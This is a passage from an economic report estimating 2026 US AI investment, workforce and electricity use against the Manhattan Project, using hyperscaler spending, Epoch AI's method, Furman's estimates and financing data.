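Amazon is the clearest case of a company whose total covers more than AI. Its $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the other $27.6 billion on everything else, including its retail warehouses and delivery network. Even the AWS part isn't all AI, since AWS also stores companies' files and runs their websites.

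One way to allow for this is to subtract what the companies spent before the boom. The five largest spent $155 billion in 2022, mostly on ordinary cloud computing, logistics and offices. If they still spend that much on such things, the rest is a reasonable estimate of their AI spending.

The totals also include spending on data centers outside the US. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, uses 70% as an approximate US share of hyperscaler spending.

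The companies also treat leases differently. Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash in the third quarter, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. Its usual headline figure, $45.2 billion, includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta counts the repayments it makes on such leases, while Alphabet reports only cash purchases. For Amazon's third quarter, Fitzgerald counts $78.7 billion, while 鲍 counts $75.9 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Using the lower figure for both Amazon and Microsoft reduces the four-company total by almost $9 billion, or 4%.

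Capital expenditure figures leave out most of the construction cost of some leased data centers. For example, Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total. Outside investors are putting up the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent on the data centers in 2028 and 2029.

The rough estimate of US AI investment below starts from the middle of the companies' forecasts, applies these adjustments, and assumes a 2026 GDP of about $32 trillion.

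| Step | Billions of dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers | 730 | 2.3% |
| Add Oracle | 795 | 2.5% |
| Keep only the 70% spent in the United States | 557 | 1.7% |
| Add xAI and the specialist firms, at their 2025 level | 595 | 1.9% |
| Subtract the US part of 2022's spending | 486 | 1.5% |

The last two rows are the useful ones. The 1.5% may be a little low, because the smaller firms have probably grown since 2025 and the table leaves out buildings that outside investors own. The 70% share is the least reliable figure here. If it were 80%, the last row would rise to about 1.7%.

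### Epoch AI's method, step by step

One can avoid most of these problems by starting from US government statistics instead of company accounts. A data center in Texas then counts whether Meta owns it or rents it, and one in Ireland doesn't. The difficulty is that the government doesn't publish a figure for AI investment, so Epoch AI assembles one from parts:

1. **Computers.** The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes private investment in computers and related equipment. Epoch AI works out how this changed as a share of GDP from 2015 to 2022, extends that trend to the present, and attributes everything above it to AI. If the old trend pointed to 0.5% of GDP and companies actually spent 1.2%, for example, the AI part would be 0.7%.
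2. **Buildings.** The Census Bureau's monthly construction survey has a separate line for data centers. Epoch AI averages the months in each quarter.
3. **Networking equipment.** The official figures mix data center equipment with telephone and office networks, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate. It starts from Arista, a company with 19% of the world market for the most common type of data center switch. Dividing Arista's sales of these switches by 19% gives a world market of about $36 billion a year, and 70% of that is about $25 billion for the United States. Epoch AI then adds an estimate for a rival type of switch made by Nvidia, the leading AI chip company.

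Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the result as 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double an earlier level of 0.7%.

The networking estimate involves the most guesswork but affects the total least, because $25 billion is less than 0.1% of GDP. The total depends almost entirely on the estimate for computers. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, put investment in computers at more than $270 billion a year in late 2025, after adjusting for inflation, and spending on data center buildings at about $42 billion.

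The trend method could overestimate AI spending if businesses are buying more ordinary computers than the old trend implies, because Epoch AI counts the extra as AI. It could also underestimate AI spending if businesses are putting off new laptops to pay for AI. A large error is unlikely, though, because Epoch AI found that growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely matches both US imports of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of AI's calculations, and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

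### Why other estimates run from 1.3% to 3.6%

The economist Jason Furman uses much the same government statistics in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He puts total US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. The part of that spending above the 2015–2022 trend is only 1.3% of GDP.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
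|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, above trend | US data centers, computers and communications equipment, minus the old trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |
| Epoch AI | US data centers and their networks, plus computers above trend | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| TS Lombard | US AI investment | 2026 | 2% |
| Wachter and Wachter | Worldwide capital expenditure of five companies | 2026 | 2.4% |
| Furman, total | All US data centers, computers and communications equipment | Latest, annual rate | 2.5% |
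| Apricitas | US data centers, computers and all software | Late 2025 | 3.5% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Projected US data centers and their power supply | Average, 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The 2% comes from TS Lombard, an investment research firm, by way of Feedbagel's *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*.

Furman's above-trend figure is slightly lower than Epoch AI's, even though it covers a later quarter, when spending was higher. This is probably because he subtracts the old trend from all three categories, while Epoch AI subtracts it only from computers.

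The highest figures measure other things. Apricitas includes more than $750 billion a year of software development, only part of which is for AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% depends on a forecast that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. The Wachters' 2.4% divides worldwide spending by American GDP, and they describe the ratio as approximate.

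The four hyperscalers spent $210 billion in the third quarter, or $840 billion at an annual rate, which happens to equal Furman's figure for the United States. This could mislead people because the two figures cover different spending. The companies' figure includes data centers abroad and Amazon's warehouses, while Furman's includes office laptops, phone networks and the spending of every other company in the country.

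Furman's figures of 1.3% and 2.5% of GDP are sensible lower and upper limits. The lower one is right only if AI has displaced none of the computers that businesses would have bought anyway, and the upper one only if every computer and router in the country counts as AI. The estimate from company accounts, 1.5% to 1.9%, falls between them, so "about 2%" is a fair round number for 2026, if slightly high. Spending is still rising quickly, and Furman expects the above-trend part alone to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of the year.

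Some of this growth reflects higher prices, so a company that doubles its spending may not get twice as many computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Apricitas reported that memory prices had more than tripled in a year.

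### Why 2% of GDP doesn't add 2% to GDP

When an American company buys a $100,000 server made in Taiwan, the statisticians who calculate GDP add $100,000 to US investment, then subtract $100,000 for the import. The purchase leaves GDP unchanged, because the production took place in Taiwan.

AI investment relies unusually heavily on imports. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% on communications equipment and 10% on construction, or 75% overall. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, so on these assumptions about 1 percentage point pays for foreign equipment and only 0.3 points pay for American goods and work.

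Apricitas traces most of these imports to Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. In November 2025 the United States imported nearly $42 billion of tariff-free computers and parts, more than 16% of its goods imports that month. The computers from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips.

The spending behind the 0.3 points could still have larger effects as it moves through the economy, for instance when construction workers spend their wages. To account for this, Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the data center boom. With the boom, GDP was about 0.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage points lower. The wider effects were small because the economy was already near full employment. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds to extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment.

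Adding the stock market boom to the model, alongside the building itself, doubled the effect on GDP to about 0.6%, because people who feel richer spend more. Furman warns that this is only one model, and it leaves out any gains from using AI.

Private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The decline can't all be blamed on AI, but it means total investment has grown by less than AI investment.

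AI spending as a share of GDP is a reasonable measure of how much the country is putting into AI, since American companies have to pay for a chip whether it is made in Taiwan or Arizona. However, the share does not measure AI's contribution to economic growth.

### How the companies pay for it

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with cash from their businesses. The usual test, as Epoch AI explains, is *free cash flow*, which is the cash from a company's operations minus its cash capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings. Three of the four largest hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow. The figures are in billions of dollars, and Amazon's cover a whole year.

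| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

The Alphabet figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the Meta figures from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Amazon (2026) attributes its own shortfall mainly to investment in AI.

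Alphabet's quarter looks worse than its underlying position because the company paid a European Union fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to other companies. Those chips count as inventory, so they aren't included in the $51.4 billion of capital expenditure. Cash from operations still grew by 13% over the first nine months of the year. But capital expenditure more than doubled in the year to the third quarter and now equals 40% of revenue.

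Microsoft still has money left over, but the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion over the past year, from $209 billion the year before. It is shrinking because capital expenditure is growing faster than cash from operations. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites Epoch AI's analysis of five companies, including Oracle, where capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by 23%. At those rates, the ratio of capital expenditure to cash from operations rises by 38% a year.

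The companies are raising the difference from investors. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought none back. It raised more than four times its shortfall, so it seems to be preparing for larger bills. Oracle, which has much smaller reserves than the others, began a $50 billion financing program in February.

Hyperscalers also get other companies to borrow for them. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, describes a common arrangement. A hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to build a data center. That company borrows most of the money from private lenders, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake and promises to rent the building for many years. The rent repays the debt. This lets the hyperscaler replace a large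 payment now with running costs later, and keeps most of the debt off its books.

AI developers without a long financial record need more help borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* gives the example of Anthropic, which lenders would normally charge a lot for the risk that it might fail. Google and Broadcom, which profit when Anthropic uses more of the chips they design, have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or its data center partner stops paying. This makes the loans cheaper without either company lending the money itself.

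Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such deals shift risk without removing it. The separate companies can carry heavy debts while the hyperscalers' accounts look healthy, and many of these companies depend on rent from the same few tenants. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, lenders could be left with buildings full of aging chips. He also thinks outsiders will find it hard to see how much is at risk.

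The chips are a particular worry because they don't last long, so lenders who finance them need their money back much sooner than those who finance buildings. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centers that last 7 to 40 years. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending goes to short-lived equipment.

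### Promises to spend more later

At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of purchases, including equipment and energy. It had another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that hadn't started. Together these come to $1.08 trillion, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that they stretch past 2031. Microsoft's leases that hadn't started more than doubled, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

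These sums shouldn't be added to this year's capital expenditure. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion is spread over many years and equals a little over five years of spending at its 2026 rate. Much of it will be counted as capital expenditure in later years, and some, such as energy, as running costs.

The hyperscalers also have commitments from their own customers. AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders, and Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business still to come. These contracts make the spending look less reckless if the customers can pay, but some of the biggest customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money themselves. If one of these developers failed, a hyperscaler could lose the contracted income and still owe its suppliers for the chips.

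## How many people and how much electricity does AI take?

AI probably employs about the same share of American workers as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, or somewhat more. It uses a clearly larger share of the country's electricity than Oak Ridge did, roughly 2.5% to 3.6% compared with 0.9%. The workforce estimate is much less certain than the electricity estimate because nobody counts AI workers as a group.

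### The workforce, layer by layer

| Layer | Workers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 15,000–30,000 | Guess, from one company's headcount |
| Hyperscaler staff working on AI | 50,000–150,000 | Guess |
| Data center construction | 319,000 | Published estimate |
| Data center operators, AI only | 10,000–70,000 | Guess, from an industry total of 501,000 |
| Chip workers in the US, AI only | 50,000–100,000 | Guess |
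| Chip and server workers abroad, AI only | 200,000–500,000 | Guess |

*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, employ few people. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's organization chart of the company, *OpenAI*. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The guess in the table assumes five such developers with 3,000 to 6,000 people each.

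The hyperscalers don't say how many of their employees work on AI. The four largest have about half a million people in the United States, not counting Amazon's warehouses, and the guess assumes that 10% to 30% of them work mainly on AI. Counting every engineer whose product has an AI feature would give a far higher number. The investment boom hasn't led to a surge in hiring at these companies, though. Apricitas found that US tech companies cut about 20,000 jobs in a year when their property and equipment grew by more than $215 billion.

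Construction workers are the largest group in the American AI workforce and the only one with a recent estimate. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 319,000 new construction jobs from building data centers, as reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) says the increase began in 2022.

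That number is less certain than it looks. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) describes the jobs as "exposed to the data center build-out", in trades such as electrical and air-conditioning contracting. It is an estimate of growth in those trades, not a count of people on data center sites, and it leaves out anyone who was already building data centers in 2022. Goldman's figure has also changed, from 216,000 in March to 212,000 at the end of May, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, gave the growth as roughly 9,000 jobs a month. At that pace the total would now be about 266,000. Either the pace of hiring doubled or Goldman revised its estimate.

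Construction spending provides a check on these estimates. *Data Centers*, from AGC, a trade association of building contractors, puts spending on data center construction at a yearly rate of $59.3 billion in May 2026. The American construction industry does about $260,000 of work a year per employee, so that spending would support around 230,000 workers, close to Goldman's figure at the time. The latest estimate, 319,000, would require spending above $80 billion a year, so it may be a little high for data centers alone, perhaps because it includes people building power lines and other utilities.

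The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives 501,000 workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. This number is far too broad for counting the people who operate AI data centers, because it includes ordinary data processing and web hosting, and most of the growth came before the AI boom. AI servers were about 14% of all servers in American data centers in 2024. If they account for the same share of workers, about 70,000 people operate them. The true number could be much lower, since new AI sites need very few people for their size.

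The estimate for the chip layer, 200,000 to 500,000 people, is the weakest and is only a guess at the order of magnitude. The US semiconductor industry employs around 350,000 people, and the table is based on the assumption that 15% to 30% of them work on AI products. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. Memory makers in South Korea and server factories in Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia employ many more, but some of that work is for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

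### Above or below the 1944 peak?

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak, or 0.23% of the US labor force at the time. The same share of today's labor force of about 170 million would be about 390,000 people. Rounding the share to 0.2% first would lower that figure to 340,000, a large enough difference to matter for this comparison.

| Who counts as an AI worker | US workers | Share of labor force | Compared with 0.23% |
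|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers only | 15,000–30,000 | 0.01–0.02% | Far below |
| Data center builders only | 319,000 | 0.19% | Slightly below |
| Builders, operators, developers and hyperscaler AI staff | 390,000–570,000 | 0.23–0.33% | Equal or above |
| The same, plus US chip workers | 440,000–670,000 | 0.26–0.39% | Above |
| Builders plus the whole data center industry | 820,000 | 0.48% | About double |
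| All jobs that data centers "support" | 5.5 million | 3% | Far above |

The third definition is the closest match to the 1944 figure, which covered construction, operations and research but left out workers at outside suppliers who made pumps and transformers for the project. On that definition, AI is 1 to 1.5 times the size of the Manhattan Project. If data centers employ only 230,000 builders, the range drops to 0.18–0.28%, and AI could be either smaller or larger than the Manhattan Project.

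The Manhattan Project had about 90,000 construction workers in April 1944, or 0.16% of the labor force. This is slightly less than Goldman's figure of 0.19% for data center construction workers.

The last row comes from NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, which says that each direct data center job supports another 4.5 jobs elsewhere, for a total of 5.5 million in 2024. That implies a million direct jobs, twice the Census Bureau's figure for the year before. An Amazon executive told Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, that the company's data center investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs last year, including jobs at local businesses that serve the workers. These totals can't be used to compare AI with the Manhattan Project, because they cover all data centers, not just those used for AI, and nobody has a matching count for 1944.

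### Thousands of builders, hundreds of operators

The data center campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, shows how the workforce changes once construction ends. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus's cost at $31.2 billion and tracks its eight buildings using satellite images and company statements. Land clearing was under way by May 2024, the first building was running in September 2025, and the last two probably started up around the beginning of November 2026.

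More than 1,000 construction workers were on site in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Later estimates are much higher. Construction Owners quotes a figure of about 6,000, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* cites Crusoe's own figure of 7,000 people on site each day. Construction Digital's *How are Data Centres Supporting Local Construction Workers?* says more than 8,000 people have worked there since 2024, but that total is cumulative, like the Manhattan Project's 610,000 hires, and shouldn't be compared with peak workforces.

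The forecast for permanent staff at Abilene was just over 100 in January 2025 and later rose to about 300, or one for about every 20 builders. Construction Digital quotes a claim that data centers typically end up with more than a thousand workers per site. Nothing published about Abilene supports that, although the Abilene figure could be higher if it included contractors' staff.

Other large sites have a similar pattern. Skinner collected these company figures:

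| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | More than 4,000 | More than 300 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | More than 6,000 | "Hundreds" |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 |

Amazon's promise is unusually generous. Brookings says large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred permanent workers.

As the Manhattan Project moved from building plants to running them, its operations and research staff grew to a peak of about 69,000, more than three-quarters of the construction peak. Y-12 alone had 22,500 employees in August 1945, about 75 times Abilene's expected permanent staff. Y-12's batch process needed far more workers than servers do, because servers mostly run unattended. At Abilene's staffing rate, 30 gigawatts of AI data centers would need only about 11,000 people, which is the basis for the low end of the guess for operators.

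If companies stopped building new sites, most jobs in the largest part of the AI workforce would end within a couple of years.

### Why spending per worker is so much higher

The Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944. Dividing that by its peak workforce gives about $7,500 per worker, or $105,000 in 2024 dollars, adjusted using the GDP price index.

The comparable AI workforce is 390,000 to 570,000 people, and AI investment inside the United States is between $486 billion and $595 billion this year. That is $850,000 to $1.5 million per worker, eight to fourteen times as much as the Manhattan Project spent per worker in 1944, after adjusting for inflation. The real gap is wider, because the AI figure covers only capital expenditure, while the 1944 figure includes wages and other running costs.

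A richer economy accounts for part of the difference in spending per worker. In 1944 the country produced about $4,100 per member of the labor force, and the project spent 1.8 times that on each of its workers. Output per member of the labor force is now about $188,000, and AI investment per worker is 4.5 to 8 times that.

Imports account for the rest. The Manhattan Project bought nearly everything in the United States, from Hanford's concrete to the blowers for K-25, and much of its money went directly to American workers as wages. Most AI money goes into computers, whose most valuable parts come from Taiwan. Apricitas reports that AI-related imports from Taiwan (computers and their parts) grew by 670% in three years. Total US imports of all goods from Taiwan reached $20.3 billion in November 2025, almost as much as imports from China.

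Furman estimates that about 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, which lets us test this explanation. Subtracting three-quarters of AI investment leaves roughly $120 billion to $150 billion spent in the United States, or $210,000 to $380,000 per worker. That is 1.1 to 2 times output per member of the labor force, compared with 1.8 times for the Manhattan Project. Relative to the size of the economy, domestic AI spending seems to employ about as many people per dollar as Manhattan Project spending did.

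At Abilene, an extreme case, $31.2 billion over about 29 months comes to $1.8 million a year for each of the 7,000 workers there at the peak. The data center construction figures come to only about $260,000 of work per builder because they leave out the chips inside the buildings.

### How much of the country's electricity?

Data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. This is the most recent historical estimate in Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. No agency meters data centers as a group, so they built the number up from equipment:

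1. Take the number of servers and AI chips shipped each year, from market research firms.
2. Assume a working life, five years for AI servers, to find how many are running.
3. Estimate the average power each type of server draws, and add storage and networking equipment.
4. Multiply by the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computers, to include cooling and power losses. The national average was 1.45 in 2024, but only about 1.15 at AI sites.

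The third step has the most guesswork, because a server draws less power when it is idle:

Average power = (power when busy × share of time busy) + (idle power × share of time idle)

Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. It averages 6.8 kilowatts if it is training a model and busy 80% of the time, and 3.2 if it is answering users' questions and busy 20% of the time. Smith and colleagues had little measured data on how busy such servers are. Raising both the busy time and the idle power of servers that answer questions adds about 20% to their forecast for 2030.

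They also assumed that all custom AI chips made for companies such as Google and Amazon go to American data centers. Some certainly go abroad, so this assumption raises the estimate.

In their model, data center electricity use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 302 billion kilowatt-hours this year. If total US electricity use has grown by 2% a year since 2024, data centers now take about 7% of it. They use more than the roughly 273 billion kilowatt-hours the whole country generated in a year during the war.

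Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use to about* (2026) reports a lower figure from a Harvard-led study, which estimates that 403 American data centers use about 82 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The two figures are compatible if the 403 sites are only part of the national total, as they appear to be.

AI's share of data center electricity is harder to estimate. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of it in 2030, or about 62% with their cooling, but their text doesn't give a share for 2024. They report that 4.2 million servers with AI chips were running that year, and that those with custom chips drew an average of 950 watts. If all 4.2 million drew about one kilowatt each, they would have used some 42 billion kilowatt-hours including cooling, or 22% of the data center total.

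AI's share in 2026 is about 35% if it is rising in a straight line from 22% to 62%, or about 50% if AI caused all of the growth since 2024. AI therefore takes roughly 2.5% to 3.6% of US electricity, three to four times the 0.9% that Reed calculated for Oak Ridge in its busiest month. Including Hanford would raise the Manhattan Project's share, but Hanford would have to have used about twice as much electricity as Oak Ridge for the project to match even the low estimate for AI.

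All data centers together could use 11.8% of electricity by 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. The share is already much higher in some places. In Oregon, it rose from roughly 3% to 23% over ten years, according to Fortune.

### The largest sites

As of September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating AI data center, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 3.5 times the average of 269 megawatts that Oak Ridge drew in August 1945. The Abilene data center, at 824 megawatts, is at about three times the Oak Ridge average.

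These ratios compare the power the data centers' computers can draw with the power Oak Ridge actually drew. Oak Ridge's equipment could deliver 310 megawatts, and Colossus 2's computers can draw three times that. The Colossus 2 figure leaves out cooling, which would raise the ratio a little.

Oak Ridge, though, used a much larger share of US electricity, at 0.9%. If Colossus 2's computers ran at full power all year, they would use about 8.3 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.2%. Matching Oak Ridge's share would take a single site drawing about 4.4 gigawatts, nearly five times as much as Colossus 2. No such site exists yet, but Advisor Perspectives mentions a policy proposal in which OpenAI discussed a 5-gigawatt campus.

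## Is AI spending larger on a like-for-like comparison?

In 2026, AI investment in the United States is about four times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project was in 1944. This is true only of the industry as a whole; no single company reaches the project's peak share once its foreign and non-AI spending is excluded. The big data centers with known prices are smaller, relative to the economy, than the largest wartime plant, and the leading AI developers each spend less on research than the Army spent on the bomb.

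The table gives the main comparisons. Shares for 2026 assume a GDP of about $32 trillion. The Manhattan Project's peak-year share was 0.42% of GDP, and the same share of 2026 GDP would be $134 billion.

| Comparison | AI | Manhattan Project | AI divided by Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers in 2026 against the whole project, adjusted for inflation | $730 billion | $31 billion | 24 |
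| US AI investment in 2026 against 1944, adjusted for inflation | $486–595 billion | $13 billion | 37–45 |
| Four hyperscalers in 2026, share of GDP | 2.3% | 0.42% | 5.4 |
| US AI investment in 2026, share of GDP | 1.5–1.9% | 0.42% | 3.6–4.4 |
| The same, without imports | 0.4–0.5% | 0.42% | 0.9–1.1 |
| One hyperscaler's whole 2026 budget | 0.44–0.69% | 0.42% | 1.0–1.6 |
| One hyperscaler's US spending on AI | 0.25–0.35% | 0.42% | 0.6–0.8 |
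| One facility: the Abilene data center against K-25 | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.4 |
| One developer's research: OpenAI in 2025 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 0.15 |
| The same against Los Alamos alone, per year | 0.06% | 0.012% | 5 |

### Adjusting only for inflation

AI spending is largest relative to the Manhattan Project when the comparison adjusts only for inflation. Using the GDP price index, the project's full cost of $2.19 billion is about $31 billion in 2024 dollars. The four largest hyperscalers spent $210 billion from July to September, or $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the project's inflation-adjusted cost roughly every two weeks.

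This compares one year of AI spending with five years of the bomb project, which actually favors the bomb. Setting the four companies' $730 billion against the project's costliest year, worth about $13 billion, raises the ratio from 24 to about 56. Counting only AI investment inside the United States brings it down to around 40. (The AI figures are in 2026 dollars, but prices have risen too little since 2024 to matter here.)

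None of these ratios accounts for growth in the US economy, which is about ten times as large after inflation as it was in 1944. Dividing the ratio of 40 by ten gives about 4, and comparing shares of GDP gives the same result.

### The same country, one year at a time

The four hyperscalers' budgets come to 2.3% of US GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, or 3% of US GDP, which would be about seven times the project's share. But that figure divides worldwide spending by US output alone. As a share of world output, the spending is almost 1%.

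Counting only AI investment inside the United States lowers AI's share of the US economy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, still around four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Even Furman's estimate of 1.3%, which excludes everything businesses might have bought without AI, is about three times that peak. The Manhattan Project's share would be larger only if the estimates of AI investment were several times too high.

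The comparison still understates AI's relative size, because the AI figures cover only capital expenditure, while the 0.42% also includes the cost of running the wartime plants. Capital spending on the plants was 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending up to the end of 1945. If that share was the same in 1944, capital spending was about 0.31% of GDP that year, and AI investment is five to six times as large. Construction probably took a larger share in 1944, so the ratio lies between four and six.

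Measured as a share of GDP, US AI investment in 2026 alone is at least one and a half times the Manhattan Project's spending over all five years. The project's yearly shares add up to 0.99%, which would be about $316 billion at today's GDP.

Excluding imports, US AI investment falls to between $120 billion and $150 billion, or 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP, while the Manhattan Project's share hardly changes. So AI is using about as large a share of the country's own labor and materials as the Manhattan Project did in 1944.

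The full 1.5% to 1.9% is still the right measure of financial commitment, but the figure without imports is better for judging how much AI spending diverts American workers, steel and concrete from other uses.

### One company alone

Each of the four hyperscalers plans to spend more than 0.4% of GDP this year, so Meta alone would outspend the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP. This would no longer be true if foreign and non-AI spending were excluded. The budgets below are the midpoints of each company's forecast range.

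| Company | 2026 budget | Share of GDP | US spending on AI | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.69% | $109 billion | 0.34% |
| Alphabet | $200 billion | 0.63% | $112 billion | 0.35% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.53% | $95 billion | 0.30% |
| Meta | $140 billion | 0.44% | $78 billion | 0.25% |

The adjustment has two steps. For Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the first step removes a fifth of the budget as ordinary business, because the five largest companies' spending in 2022 was about a fifth of what they spend now. Amazon needs separate treatment because it has so many warehouses. Fitzgerald's figures imply that its cloud arm, AWS, took about 71% of its capital expenditure from April to September, and the table keeps only that part. The second step assumes that 70% of the remaining money at all four companies goes to sites in the United States.

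The 70% is an industry-wide approximation, and individual companies could be well above or below it. Alphabet would reach 0.42% of GDP if it spent about 84% of its AI money in the United States, and Amazon would need to spend about 86% there. Microsoft would barely reach that level if it spent all its AI money domestically. Meta would fall short even then, although its budget leaves out what outside investors are paying toward its data centers in Louisiana and Texas.

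The combined spending of any two of the four companies exceeds the Manhattan Project's as a share of GDP. The smallest pair, Microsoft and Meta, comes to about 0.54%.

Alphabet alone will probably pass 0.42% of GDP soon, even on the strict count. Its American AI spending would need to rise by about a quarter, allowing for growth in GDP. Its total capital expenditure more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and it expects another significant increase in 2027.

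### The largest single plants

K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, cost $512 million through 1945. That was equal to 0.23% of 1944 GDP, a share that would be about $73 billion today. The Abilene data center costs $31.2 billion, or about 0.10% of GDP, so K-25 was more than twice as large relative to the economy. Excluding K-25's operating costs lowers its modern equivalent to about $65 billion, still twice Abilene's cost.

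Dividing a cost spread over several years by one year's GDP is normally a mistake, as with the canal. It distorts this comparison little because both facilities took between two and three years to build and both calculations treat the cost the same way.

Adjusting only for inflation reverses the result. K-25 cost about $7 billion in 2024 dollars, so Abilene is more than four times as expensive. Both results are true, so a writer can make either facility look bigger by choosing the measure.

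| Facility | Cost | Share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | $1,188 million | 0.53% | $169 billion |
| K-25 | $512 million | 0.23% | $73 billion |
| Y-12 | $478 million | 0.21% | $68 billion |
| Hanford | $390 million | 0.17% | $56 billion |
| Meta's Louisiana and Texas projects together | $41 billion | 0.13% | $41 billion |
| Abilene | $31.2 billion | 0.10% | $31.2 billion |

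Nobody has published a price for Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center. At Abilene's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would cost roughly $36 billion, half the amount that would match K-25's share of GDP. A data center would need about 1.9 gigawatts to match that share. To match the share spent on all of Oak Ridge, it would need about 4.5 gigawatts, almost exactly the size that would also match Oak Ridge's share of the country's electricity.

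Unlike data centers, the wartime plants had to be big. Gaseous diffusion passes uranium through thousands of stages in sequence, so half a cascade would produce uranium that is no use in a bomb. Computers that answer customers' questions can be in fifty different places, and companies spread them out to find power and land. Training a very large model is a better reason to put everything on one site. Berg and Ho estimated that a national AI project could build 7.4 gigawatts in a single place by the end of 2027, nine times Abilene's capacity. At Abilene's prices that would cost about $280 billion, almost four times K-25's equivalent, and no company has built anything close to it.

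### What does development alone cost?

The Manhattan Project's money went toward developing a new weapon, whereas much AI spending pays for running existing models for users. A fair comparison might therefore count only the cost of developing new models.

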